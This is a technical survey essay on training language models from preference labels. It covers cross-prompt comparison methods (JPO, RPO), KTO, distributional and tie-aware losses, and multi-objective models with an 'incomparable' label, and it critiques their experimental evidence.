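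The paper also doesn't specify whether the software counted the prompt's tokens when calculating probabilities. The appendix proves only that JPO reduces to DPO when the prompts match, and otherwise refers to TRL's DPO code. DPO uses only the probability of the response given the prompt, so code written for it doesn't need to score the prompt. If Bansal and colleagues changed the data but not that calculation, their experiments used a loss with only answer terms. This would close the loophole, but it would also treat Z(x) as the same for every prompt, and the derivation of the joint objective wouldn't apply. Anyone building on JPO should check the released code for this before deciding what the results support.

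### Results on Mistral-7B

Bansal and colleagues first trained Mistral-7B, an open language model from 2023, to imitate example responses, then applied DPO, JPO or KTO, which learns from responses labelled individually as good or bad. On 500 unseen prompts from each dataset, GPT-3.5 compared the trained model's response with the dataset's reference response. The win rates below are averages over three training runs and three settings for the randomness of the model's output.

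| Training | TL;DR | Anthropic-Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.8% | 57.4% |
| DPO | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| KTO | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| JPO | 72.9% | 75.0% |

JPO beat DPO by 5.2 percentage points on summaries and 3.3 on chatbot answers. The gain was larger on summaries, where the task is the same for every prompt and responses to different prompts are therefore more alike.

JPO also had about twice as much preference data in this comparison. For TL;DR, GPT-3.5 supplied roughly 7,200 decisive same-prompt labels and 7,700 cross-prompt ones. DPO trained on the first set and JPO on both. The researchers therefore ran a fairer test on TL;DR, giving JPO an equal mix of the two kinds and no more pairs than DPO. JPO won 71.9% of its comparisons, still 4.2 points more than DPO. This is the strongest result in the paper, because replacing half of the same-prompt comparisons with cross-prompt ones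 seems to have helped.

Without any cross-prompt labels, KTO reached 71.4% on the same task, only half a point below JPO in the equal-data test. JPO's advantage over DPO on summaries may therefore come less from the new judgements than from some weakness of DPO in this setting. On Anthropic-Helpful, where JPO led KTO by 3.5 points, the paper doesn't report an equal-data test.

The version that Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues published in 2025 also gives the result of each run.

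| Dataset | Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | DPO | 64.8% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| TL;DR | JPO | 68.7% | 74.7% | 75.3% |
| Anthropic-Helpful | DPO | 68.1% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic-Helpful | JPO | 72.0% | 76.3% | 76.7% |

On TL;DR, the best and worst runs differ by 4.6 points for DPO and 6.6 for JPO, about as much as the average gap between the methods. The worst JPO run scores below the best DPO run on both datasets. But JPO scores higher than DPO in every numbered run, and run 1 is the lowest for both methods, which suggests that runs with the same number had something in common. If they did, JPO's lead is more consistent than the overall spread implies. A single win rate near 70% on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points, so differences of a point or less, including KTO's shortfall in the equal-data test, mean little.

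More cross-prompt data helped only up to a point. With 100 comparisons from TL;DR, the win rate was 42.4%, below the 46.6% of the model trained by imitation alone at the same randomness setting. It rose to 71.7% with 9,000 comparisons, but changed by less than a percentage point between 4,000 and 9,000. The paper counts 7,700 decisive cross-prompt labels for TL;DR, so the 9,000 figure may include ties. The 70 million possible pairs are therefore less useful than their number suggests, unless a developer can find the informative ones, a problem Bansal and colleagues leave to future work.

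They also tested JPO on AlpacaEval2, a broader set of prompts with a win rate that corrects for response length, and found it 1.8 points better than DPO. This experiment can't show that people's judgements across prompts are useful, because it didn't use any. The researchers instead took UltraFeedback, a public dataset of same-prompt comparisons, paired a chosen response to one prompt with a rejected response to another, and assumed that the chosen one was better. In their own annotation study, annotators did not prefer the previously chosen response in 48% of such pairs. If UltraFeedback is similar, annotators would disagree with nearly half of these labels. The gain might come from the loss function, from extra contrast between good and bad responses, or from tuning, since the appendix describes trying three learning rates for JPO and using a published recipe for DPO.

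A more basic problem with the main results is that GPT-3.5 both labelled the training data and judged the trained models. If it favours a certain length or tone, the models learn that preference from its labels and then score higher for it. DPO benefits too, because GPT-3.5 also supplied the same-prompt labels, so the overlap inflates both methods' win rates and doesn't by itself explain the gap between them. But JPO trained on twice as many GPT-3.5 labels in the main comparison, and even with equal data, cross-prompt labels might be a more efficient way to learn GPT-3.5's preferences. Those preferences don't closely match people's, since GPT-3.5 agreed with the crowdworkers on only 60% of cross-prompt comparisons of summaries. The paper reports no human evaluation of the trained models.

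Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 are older models, and there appears to be no published replication with newer models, other judges or human evaluators. The 2024 experiments suggest that training a small model on cross-prompt labels can avoid damaging it and may improve it. They don't show whether a current model would benefit.

### Fried rice and stolen wifi

Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that some comparisons across prompts may not make sense. Their example compares a response to "how to cook fried rice?" with a response to a harmful request, "how to steal my neighbor's wifi?". They expect annotators to be biased towards either the helpful or the harmful response in such cases.

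Suppose one prompt asks for a rice recipe and another asks how to steal wifi. The assistant gives a decent recipe and politely refuses the second request, so both responses are right for their prompts. An annotator who values usefulness will probably choose the recipe, and JPO will then make the refusal less likely, even though nobody thought the assistant should have complied. An annotator who values good judgement might choose the refusal, and training would then make a good recipe less likely. Comparing responses to the same prompt avoids this particular mistake, because the alternative to the refusal is a response that explains how to steal wifi.

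The researchers suggest using the similarity of the prompts to decide which responses to compare. That fits their results, since JPO's largest gain over DPO was on summaries, but it gives up part of the method's appeal. Such a rule would keep most of the 70 million pairs in TL;DR, because every prompt there asks for a summary. It would keep far fewer in a collection of ordinary chatbot requests, and would probably exclude the comparison between the charming bear story and the list of career ideas.

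A developer would also have to decide what counts as similar. A question about securing your own wifi is close in topic and vocabulary to the question about stealing a neighbour's, but the assistant should give instructions for the first and refuse the second. The question about fried rice is on an unrelated topic, yet it has more in common with the security question because the assistant should help with both.

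## When answers to different prompts share a common scale

Ranking a charming bear story against a useful list of career ideas makes sense only if a single measure applies to both. The mathematics of cross-prompt comparison assumes that a reward function r(x, y) provides this measure by giving every combination of prompt and response a number, and that people choose by comparing those numbers, whether or not the prompts match.

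*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) discusses when answers to different prompts could plausibly share a common scale. If people's choices follow a single reward function, any two responses are comparable. Prompts that differ by a word but mean the same thing are the easy case, because the same responses will probably be helpful for both. But the function may be "very rough", changing so sharply between prompts that what a model learns about one is useless for another. For example, adding "in French" to a request for career ideas barely changes the prompt, but it makes a good English list a bad answer. Shen and colleagues still think cross-prompt labels might help if prompts vary in a limited number of ways and the reward changes smoothly along them.

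The common-scale assumption has two parts. Cross-prompt questions have answers only if the function exists, and those answers help a model with new prompts only if the function is reasonably smooth. If an annotator has no ranking of the story and the list, smoothness does not provide one.

### Why cross-prompt labels could be cleaner

The same three researchers had made a theoretical case for cross-prompt labels a few months earlier. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators make fewer mistakes when the gap in quality between two responses is wider. In the simplest version,

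P(correct label) = σ(k × gap)

where k measures the annotator's skill. If k is 0, the annotator is flipping a coin, and if k is very large, the label is almost always right.

Two responses that one model writes to the same prompt are often about equally good. Responses to different prompts can also differ because some prompts get better answers than others. Suppose the scores for each prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and k is 1. A same-prompt label is then correct 72.5% of the time. If the average score also varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 1, a cross-prompt label is correct 77.8% of the time. (The paper gives these percentages for variances twice as large, which doesn't match its formula.) Sun and colleagues prove that cross-prompt labels are on average at least as accurate as same-prompt labels whenever the scores for every prompt follow the same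 symmetric, single-peaked shape and accuracy rises with the score gap at a diminishing rate.

The proof assumes that accuracy depends only on the gap. But comparing a story with a list may be harder than comparing two lists, even when the gap is the same, and the limited human evidence suggests that it is. Annotators should agree more often when labels are more accurate, but crowdworkers in the JPO study agreed less often on cross-prompt labels than on same-prompt ones. The difference was slight for chatbot answers and clear for summaries.

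Some of the extra accuracy is also of little use. When a gap is wide because one prompt is much easier than the other, the label mostly records the difference between the two prompts' constants, which a chatbot doesn't need.

Very wide gaps are uninformative for another reason. Shen and colleagues point out that a chess match between a world champion and a beginner says little about how good either player is. They measure the value of a comparison by its Fisher information, which tells a statistician how precisely the data pin down a model's parameters. For a pair that differs in one feature, this is

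(difference in the feature)² × p(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the better response wins. The first factor favours pairs that differ a lot, while the second shrinks towards zero as the result becomes a foregone conclusion. The product is largest when the better response wins about 92% of the time.

### Experiments with a simulated annotator

Sun and colleagues tested the idea in a study of over 12,000 runs, which also covered other questions, such as how well reward models cope with noisy labels. They used Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B as base models, each with and without further training on example answers, and two sets of prompts from Anthropic, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. In the main cross-prompt experiment, they trained each reward model on 40,000 labelled pairs, then used it to pick the best of 500 responses to each new prompt.

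The reward models trained on cross-prompt labels picked better responses. To find out why, the researchers generated ten responses to each prompt and tested two artificial ways of pairing them. When they paired the two middle-ranked responses, which were nearly equal in quality, same-prompt labels often failed to produce a useful reward model, and switching to cross-prompt labels helped a great deal. When they paired the best response with the worst, most of the benefit disappeared, although cross-prompt labels did no obvious harm.

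Sun and colleagues also report that two randomly chosen responses to a prompt differ about as little as the two middle-ranked ones, and conclude that developers are likely to see the benefit in practice. This is surprising because, if scores follow a bell curve, two random responses differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, while the middle two of ten differ by only about 0.25. The benefit in practice may therefore be smaller than the artificial case suggests.

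In their 2025 paper, Shen and colleagues asked which pairs a developer should pay to have labelled. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which gave 22,500 same-prompt pairs and about 12.5 million cross-prompt pairs (the paper's figure of 25 million counts each pair in both orders). They randomly sampled 20,000 candidate pairs from one of the two pools and used each of eight strategies to select up to 1,000 of them for labelling. In most cases, reward models learned faster from cross-prompt pairs.

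The strategy that gained most picks pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict with the current reward model. It avoids pairs with a wide predicted gap, so wider gaps can't fully explain the gain. Even when their scores are close, responses to different prompts also differ in more features than responses to the same prompt, which probably gives the reward model more to learn from.

In both studies, an existing reward model scored every response, and the researchers converted the scores into labels without human annotators, adding errors that were more frequent when two scores were close. They used the same kind of model to judge the results. An annotator like this has a common scale by construction. It scores both the bear story and the career list, so the two can always be compared, and their label is no more likely to be wrong than the label for two lists with the same score gap. If the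 model's developers trained it only on same-prompt comparisons, as is usual, their data didn't determine how its scores for different prompts should relate.

The experiments are therefore good evidence that cross-prompt labels can improve a reward model when the annotator has a common scale, but they assume, without testing, that people have such a scale for unlike tasks.

A direct test would have to look at one person's judgements. That person could compare the career list with the bear story, the story with a summary of a news article, and the list with the summary. On a common scale, someone who preferred the list to the story and the story to the summary would also prefer the list to the summary. The small improvement test would work too. If someone can't rank the list against the story, and still can't after we add a sixth good idea to the list, then the two were not equal on a common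 scale.

### Contrasting responses by the similarity of their prompts

It is also possible to learn from responses to different prompts without asking anyone to compare them. *Relative Preference Optimization* does this by reusing same-prompt labels. The method, RPO, takes a batch of training data and contrasts every chosen response with every rejected one, including those that answer other prompts. For chosen response i and rejected response j, it calculates

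sᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ × β ( log [π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π_ref(yᵢ | xᵢ)] − log [π(yⱼ | xⱼ) / π_ref(yⱼ | xⱼ)] )

and the loss is the average of −log σ(sᵢⱼ). Apart from the weight wᵢⱼ, this is DPO's loss with two different prompts in it. The weight depends on the distance dᵢⱼ between the two prompts, which a separate language model estimates from their meaning:

wᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ / τ) / (sum of exp(−dᵢₖ / τ) over all rejected responses k in the batch)

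Suppose a chosen response is compared with three rejected ones, whose prompts are at distances of 0 (the same prompt), 0.3 (a related one) and 0.9 (an unrelated one) from its own. If τ is 0.5, the weights are 58%, 32% and 10%. The printed formula has a cosine in place of the distance. A cosine normally measures similarity, so the formula as written would favour unrelated prompts, but the paper calls the cosine a distance, and the formula is clearly meant to favour related ones. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) adapts the method to diffusion models, which many image generators use, and repeats the formula unchanged.

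RPO has no counterpart to JPO's instruction term. It leaves out β log Z(xᵢ) − β log Z(xⱼ) on the grounds that similar prompts should have similar constants and that the weights reduce the influence of dissimilar prompts. The paper lists this omission as a limitation and suggests training a network to estimate Z(x).

The researchers tested several weightings on chatbot prompts with Mistral-7B. GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with the chosen responses in the dataset.

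| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 72.3% |
| RPO, all contrasts weighted equally | 68.4% |
| RPO, 80% of the weight on same-prompt contrasts | 69.9% |
| RPO, weighted by similarity | 78.5% |

Nearly all of the paper's win rates are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 prompts and a standard error of almost 3 points for each figure. The drop from DPO to equal weighting could be due to chance, but the 10-point difference between equal weighting and similarity weighting probably isn't. RPO with similarity weighting also beat DPO on other models and tasks, by margins from 1 point on summaries to 9 points on chatbot answers with the larger of two Llama 2 models.

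Random cross-prompt pairs may have succeeded in Sun and colleagues' experiments, despite the poor result for equal weighting, because their simulated annotator compared the two responses. RPO instead assumes that a response chosen for one prompt is better than a response rejected for another. In the JPO study, annotators did not prefer the chosen response in nearly half of such pairs. Giving more weight to similar prompts probably helps because the assumption is most often true for them.

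### Marking each response good or bad

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, do away with comparisons altogether. An annotator marks each response as good or bad for its own prompt. The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. KTO assigns a response the value

σ( β (log-ratio − z₀) ) if it is marked good, and σ( β (z₀ − log-ratio) ) if it is marked bad

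where the log-ratio is the same as in DPO and z₀ is the reference point. With the default settings, the loss is 1 minus the average value. Training therefore pushes good responses above the reference point and bad ones below it, but it has little effect on responses that are already far from it on either side. This limits the damage from mislabelled examples, though the model may also fail to learn from difficult examples with correct labels.

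Good-or-bad labels suit the fried rice and stolen wifi case because an annotator can mark both the recipe and the refusal as good without ranking them. But the annotator needs a standard for "good" in each task, and the standards for a story and a list may not be equally strict.

The reference point, z₀, also puts answers to different prompts on a common scale. In theory, each prompt has its own z₀, the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Because this is slow to estimate, the software instead pairs each prompt in a batch with the response to the next prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and uses the result (or zero, if it is negative) for the whole batch. A career list and a bear story in the same batch are therefore measured from the same point.

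In principle, such labels could contain information that comparisons lack. Adding 10 points to the score of every response to one prompt changes no preference between those responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that it does change their values if the reference point stays fixed, because responses that were below that point may now be above it. But the trained policy can't fully reflect this shift. Its probabilities for the responses to a prompt must add up to one, so it can't make all of them more likely.

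KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, replacing DPO with KTO raised one model's accuracy from 40% to 53.5%. Most of these experiments used preference pairs and treated every chosen response as good and every rejected one as bad, an assumption the researchers call naive. A more relevant test kept only one response per prompt, so the model could not compare responses to the same prompt. On the OpenAssistant dataset, this cut KTO's training data by 72%. The KTO model's answers still beat the dataset's own in 63.1% of comparisons, against 60% for the DPO model. The margins of error, nearly 4 points each, overlap, so the result supports only the conclusion that KTO did about as well as DPO without any paired responses.

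Other researchers have had mixed results with KTO. It beat DPO on summaries in the JPO study, but in the RPO experiments with Mistral-7B its win rate on chatbot prompts was 61.1%, 11 points lower than DPO's. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that KTO usually needs a learning rate 2 to 10 times as high as DPO's, so differences in tuning may partly explain the mixed results. They don't claim that any one loss is best for every purpose. *MR-Align* (2025) includes KTO in a method for making reasoning models more factual, citing its tolerance of unequal numbers of good and bad labels.

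KTO also differs from DPO when annotators disagree about two responses to one prompt. If the reference model gives a much higher probability to the response that a minority prefers, the best DPO policy may still give that response the higher probability, whereas a KTO update moves towards the majority's choice. This is an improvement if the minority is mistaken, but if the two responses are the complete reply and the gentle one, the majority's choice may only show which quality more annotators valued.

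### Comparing whole groups of responses

In *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) compare good and bad responses as groups. They aim to make the log-ratios of the good responses higher at every percentile, so that the lowest log-ratio among the good responses is higher than the lowest among the bad ones, the good median is higher than the bad median, and so on. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance.

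To train towards it, the software sorts the log-ratios of n good responses from lowest to highest, does the same for n bad ones, and matches them by rank. Writing uᵢ and vᵢ for the i-th lowest value in each group,

loss = average over i of log(1 + exp(−β(uᵢ − vᵢ)))

This is the DPO loss again, with the responses paired by rank instead of by prompt. The method gets its name, alignment via optimal transport, from a theorem about moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. When the values lie on a line and the cost is convex, as here, matching by rank minimises that total.

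Suppose three good responses have log-ratios of −0.3, 0.2 and 1.5, and three bad ones have −1.0, 0.1 and 0.5. The matched gaps are 0.7, 0.1 and 1.0, so the good group dominates, even though its lowest log-ratio is below two of the bad ones. The loss doesn't require any particular good response to rank above any particular bad one, which makes it less demanding than RPO when the prompts have little in common.

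Melnyk and colleagues report that their method separated chosen from rejected responses more widely than DPO or KTO at every percentile, and that it produced one of the highest-scoring 7-billion-parameter models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard at the time. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) presents this objective as an application of one-dimensional optimal transport. The method still sorts all log-ratios on one scale without correcting for Z(x), so a log-ratio of 0.2 counts the same for a bear story as for a list of career ideas.

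## Letting annotators say that neither response is better

An annotator who can't rank the bear story against the list of career ideas could say so if the form allowed it, but training usually has no use for that answer. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar responses before running DPO. The developers of Qwen2 built their pairs only from the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest, so both teams threw away judgements that somebody had paid for.

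### Adding ties to the Bradley-Terry model

In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper gave the Bradley-Terry model a third outcome. They reasoned that a judge whose senses aren't sharp enough to detect a small difference will declare a tie, so a response wins only if it seems better by more than some threshold t. If d is the gap between the two scores,

P(y₁ wins) = σ(d − t)

P(y₂ wins) = σ(−d − t)

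P(tie) = 1 − P(y₁ wins) − P(y₂ wins)

When t is zero, this model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. Chen and colleagues set t to log 3, about 1.1, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. With a gap of 1, the better response then wins 48% of the time, ties 42% and loses 11%. With a gap of 2, it wins 71% of the time and ties 25%. Davidson's similar 1970 model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning.

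*TODO* (Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization; Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) builds Rao and Kupper's model into DPO. One motivating example is a pair of answers about the career of the dancer Ninette de Valois. GPT-4 had given both answers 8.5, yet a popular dataset listed one as chosen and the other as rejected. In TODO, d is the difference between the two implicit rewards, and the loss is the negative log probability of the recorded outcome. Training on a win pushes d beyond the threshold. Training on a tie pulls d towards zero, and changes nothing if d is already zero. DPO would have to treat one of the tied responses as the winner and push their rewards apart.

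Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on sets of 20,000 pairs, in which the share of ties ranged from none to 30%. They report that TODO predicted preferences better than DPO on 1,500 new pairs and on RewardBench, and also did better on MT Bench, a test of conversation over several turns. The new pairs contained no ties, so they tested how well the models pick winners but not whether they recognise ties. TODO also beat DPO when the training data had no ties. In that case, its loss differs from DPO's only in requiring the preferred response to win by a margin, so at least some of the advantage must come from the margin.

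Chen and colleagues tested both tie models on translation and summarisation. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence, then used the best and worst as a clear pair and the two with the closest quality scores as a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better version as the winner, made the results worse, but adding them as ties did not. In both cases the trained model stayed closer to the reference model, which makes sense because an even split does not push the model to change the relative probabilities of two responses.

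### Why a tie is the wrong label for an incommensurable pair

Rao and Kupper had in mind ties like that between two translations of one sentence with nearly the same quality score. The complete reply A and the gentle reply B to the frightened patient are a different case. A tie label pulls their scores together, but an annotator who can't rank A against B may still be unable to rank a slightly improved A against B, as in the small improvement test.

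A defender of tie models could answer that a wide threshold allows this. Suppose A+ is A with an extra fact, B's score is halfway between theirs, and the threshold is more than half the gap between A and A+ but less than the whole gap. Then A+ beats A more than half the time, while B neither beats nor loses to either of them more than half the time.

The answer fails if we improve both replies. Let B+ be reply B with one more comforting sentence. The annotator prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but still can't rank A+ against B or B+ against A. In the tie model, a response wins more than half the time only if it leads by more than t, so the two clear preferences require

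[r(A+) − r(A)] + [r(B+) − r(B)] > 2t

and the two comparisons without a preference require

[r(A+) − r(B)] + [r(B+) − r(A)] ≤ 2t

The left-hand sides are the same sum in a different order, so the two conditions can't both hold, however wide the threshold is. The argument also applies to Davidson's model and to any other model in which the chance of winning rises with the gap between two scores.

Some ties in existing data may be of this kind. Guo and colleagues counted two responses as tied if they had the same overall quality score, a weighted combination of ratings for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well a response expresses its confidence. If helpfulness and honesty had equal weight, a response rated 10 for helpfulness and 7 for honesty would tie with one rated 7 and 10, and also with one rated 8.5 on both.

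### Indifference and indecision

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern utility theory, questioned its assumption of completeness, which says that a person can compare any two options. In 1962 Robert Aumann developed a version of the theory without it. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) take up his argument in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*. On their account, Aumann held that a person who can't choose between two options need not be irrational, and that forcing her to choose violates her rationality. Training methods that discard such a pair as an annotator's error are therefore mistaken, because her refusal to choose may be the most accurate answer available.

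Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok showed in 2006 how to tell indifference from indecision by looking at choices from different sets of options. If someone is indifferent between two options, those options are interchangeable whatever else is available. Suppose an annotator who may approve more than one reply accepts both A and B when they are the only two. If we then add A+, which is clearly better than A, an indifferent annotator should drop both A and B. An undecided annotator drops A but still accepts B. Standard theory rules out the second pattern because it treats two options accepted together as equally good.

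The test requires letting annotators say that neither response is better, and asking them more than one question about the same responses. Like other evidence from choices, it can't distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty.

### Four labels and two objectives

Drago and colleagues ask annotators to give each pair one of four labels: the first is preferred, the second is preferred, the annotator is indifferent, or the two are incomparable. Their framework, comparison-based reinforcement learning, is written for any sequence of actions, such as a car's route, but the mathematics applies equally well to model responses.

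They assume that the annotator judges every response on d objectives, which the developer has to list in advance, and that the labels depend only on the differences δ₁, …, δ_d between the two responses. A model of the annotator should then meet these requirements:

- As one response becomes far better on every objective, the likeliest label is a preference for it.
- When the responses are equal on every objective, the likeliest label is "indifferent".
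- As the first response becomes far better on some objectives and far worse on the others, by equal amounts, the likeliest label is "incomparable".

Their proposal, the multi-objective Bradley-Terry model, gives each label a score:

first preferred: (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2

second preferred: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2

indifferent: α

incomparable: γ × √d × SD(δ) + β

The probability of a label is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. SD is the standard deviation of the differences, which is zero when they are all the same and large when one response is much better on some objectives and much worse on others. γ sets how sensitive the annotator is to such conflict, while α and β set a general readiness to answer "indifferent" or "incomparable". This β is unrelated to the one in DPO. With one objective and no "incomparable" label, the formulas reduce to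 Davidson's tie model.

For two objectives, √2 × SD(δ) equals |δ₁ − δ₂| / √2. For example, the objectives might be information and gentleness, with α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1. If A is 2 points more informative than B but 2 points less gentle, the two preference labels both score 0, "indifferent" scores 0.5, and "incomparable" scores 4/√2, or 2.83. The probability of "incomparable" is then 82%.

| γ | Difference (information, gentleness) | First preferred | Second preferred | Indifferent | Incomparable |
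|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −2) | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% |
| 1 | (2, 2) | 73% | 1% | 16% | 10% |
| 1 | (2, 0) | 31% | 4% | 19% | 46% |
| 0.5 | (2, −2) | 13% | 13% | 21% | 53% |
| 0.5 | (2, 0) | 40% | 5% | 24% | 30% |

Most trade-offs aren't perfectly balanced. Suppose the first response gains a on one objective and loses b on the other. With β at 0, "first preferred" scores higher than "incomparable" if

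(a − b) / 2 > γ (a + b) / √2

which rearranges to

(a − b) / (a + b) > √2 × γ

The left-hand side measures how unequal the gain and the loss are. It is 0 when they are equal and 1 when there is no loss. With γ at 0.5, it has to exceed 0.71, so the gain must be at least 5.8 times the loss. With γ at 0.25, the gain only has to be a little over twice the loss.

With γ at 1, the left-hand side would have to exceed 1.41, which is impossible, so no gain could make up for even the smallest loss. The third row of the table shows a worse consequence. One response is more informative and exactly as gentle, so it is better by Pareto dominance, but the model predicts that annotators will call the pair incomparable more often than they prefer the better response. Drago and colleagues trace the fault to the standard deviation, which also rises when one objective improves more than another, even if neither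 gets worse. For two objectives, keeping γ below 0.71 avoids the problem. For three, γ has to lie between 0.31 and 0.61. With four or more, no value of γ avoids the problem and also meets the original requirements. This is a serious limit for judgements as varied as those about chatbot responses.

### Why the loss can't be convex

The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the gap between two scores, so it curves upwards and has no false low points where training could get stuck. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with two or more objectives can both meet their requirements and keep the loss convex for all four labels.

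Their proof uses differences of the form (x, −x), where the first response is better than the second by x on one objective and worse by x on the other. Suppose the loss for every label, which is the negative logarithm of its probability, were convex along this line.

1. At both far ends, "incomparable" must be the likeliest of the four labels, so its probability there is above 1/4 and its loss levels off at a finite value. A convex curve that has started to rise must keep rising at least as steeply, so one that levels off in both directions has to be flat. "Incomparable" therefore has the same probability, p, all along the line.
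2. In the middle, where x is 0, "indifferent" must be likelier than "incomparable". Its probability there is above p, and p must be below 1/2.
3. At the far ends, "indifferent" must be less likely than p. If its probability levelled off above zero at either end, its loss could never rise on the way there, so the label would be at least as likely at that end as in the middle. That contradicts step 2, so its probability must fall to zero at both ends.
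4. The two preference labels then share the remaining 1 − p at each end. Each is less likely than p, so each has a probability above 1 − 2p, which is positive. Their losses also level off in both directions, and by the reasoning in step 1 they are flat.
5. Three constant probabilities leave a constant for the fourth. "Indifferent" must therefore have a probability of zero everywhere, even in the middle, where it should be the likeliest label.

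Training may settle on a solution that isn't the best one. Drago and colleagues bound the resulting error by the sum of two terms. One shrinks as the dataset grows, but the other is proportional to how often the annotator answers "incomparable" and doesn't shrink. For two objectives, they also give a procedure that finds the global minimum by solving a finite number of convex problems. These results matter most for the simple linear models they analyse. The loss of a reward model built from a language model has many suboptimal local minima even with ordinary Bradley-Terry labels, and developers routinely train such models successfully.

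### What the four labels can't identify

Even unlimited data wouldn't determine every part of the model. If we multiply the disagreement between objectives by some factor and divide γ by the same factor, the probability of every label stays the same. For example, a difference of (2, 0) with γ = 1 produces exactly the same probabilities as a difference of (3, −1) with γ = 0.5. In the first description one response is simply better, while in the second it is more informative but less gentle, and a developer couldn't learn from the labels which is right. The developer has to set γ by convention, so the rule that a gain must be 5.8 times the loss depends partly on that convention.

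The labels determine the sum of the objectives, and so which behaviour is best if all the objectives count equally. If there are two objectives, the labels also determine the conflict between them, except for its scale and which objective is which. A developer would learn that the annotator cares about two things, but would have to work out which one is gentleness. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the labels equally well, because the objectives can be blended into one another under the model.

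The paper's only experiment shows the blending. Drago and colleagues simulated an annotator that compared paths through a grid of 25 cells, and trained on 5,000 of its labels. With two objectives, reaching a target cell and staying near the top row, they recovered the first almost exactly and the pattern of the second. When they added a third, avoiding obstacles, part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the estimates of the other two. The simulated annotator followed the multi-objective Bradley-Terry formulas, and the learner was given the value of γ. The experiment therefore illustrates the theory but does not test whether people use the four labels in this way.

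### Can annotators tell conflict from doubt?

Wang considers adding an "incommensurable" option alongside "equal" but doubts that it would work. Respondents would have to distinguish incommensurability from both uncertainty and indifference, which Wang thinks takes rigorous conceptual work that few people have done. A developer could hire trained experts, but a small group of them would represent the public poorly.

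Drago and colleagues' framework is vulnerable to this objection. They acknowledge that a pair may seem incomparable because the request is ambiguous or information is missing, but they choose to model only genuine conflict between objectives. If an annotator answers "incomparable" because she can't check a medical claim, her answer can only count in their model as evidence of strong conflict between the objectives. The parameter β can account for some of these answers, but only if doubt is about equally common for every pair, and annotators surely have doubts more often about survival figures than about a bear story.

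Psychological experiments, which Drago and colleagues review, partly support Wang. Tversky and Shafir found in 1992 that people are more likely to put off a decision when the options conflict. Dhar found in 1997 that they also do so when the options are about equally attractive. Annotators would therefore press a single "I can't choose" button for both kinds of pair. But Costa-Gomes and colleagues found in 2022 that people who were free to defer chose more consistently than people who had to decide. A model with incomplete preferences also explained their behaviour better than the standard theory.

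Wang's objection is therefore convincing about what the label means, but it is a much weaker reason to keep forcing a choice, because a forced choice also mixes conflict, doubt and indifference, and adds a false winner. Annotators wouldn't need to draw these philosophical distinctions themselves, since the form could use simple follow-up questions. If they say that they can't choose, it could ask whether knowing something more about the user would settle it, which would identify many cases of doubt. It could then show a slightly improved version of one response and ask again. A preference for the improved version would identify many ties. Asking these questions about a sample of pairs would at least show a developer how often the "incomparable" label reflects conflict, doubt or indifference.

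### Asking a language model to admit that it can't decide

Much preference data now comes from language models, so it also matters whether a model would use such an option correctly. The closest evidence is *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, August 2026). The study gave four models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b) descriptions of people's preferences, then asked questions that the descriptions either settled or left open. Some questions asked for the rank of an item missing from a person's list, and others asked which of two items or bundles the person preferred. On the open questions, an answer counted as correct only if it indicated that the answer could not be determined.

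Accuracy was much lower on the open questions than on matching questions with a definite answer, and in several settings it fell almost to zero. The models did best when they only had to identify a missing item, and worst when nothing was missing and they had to determine that no answer followed. Their answers rarely stated that they relied on an assumption, and giving credit to those that did left the gap essentially unchanged.

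The bundle questions are the closest to comparing unlike responses. If a person ranks four items, the ranking doesn't show whether they would rather have a bundle of the first and fourth or a bundle of the second and third, since neither bundle is better item by item. All four models nearly always picked the bundle containing the single most preferred item, even when it held only that item and the other bundle held 20. A model that judged the replies to the frightened patient in this way would silently put one quality ahead of all the others.

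Hosseini and colleagues also varied the answer format. The models answered freely in the basic version, a second version added "if known" to the question, and a third offered multiple-choice answers, including one that there wasn't enough information to decide. Both changes helped on some tasks, and multiple choice helped most. But when the models had to trace a chain of stated preferences, multiple choice made Gemini better at spotting pairs with no chain between them, while Claude began to choose "not enough information" even when a chain existed.

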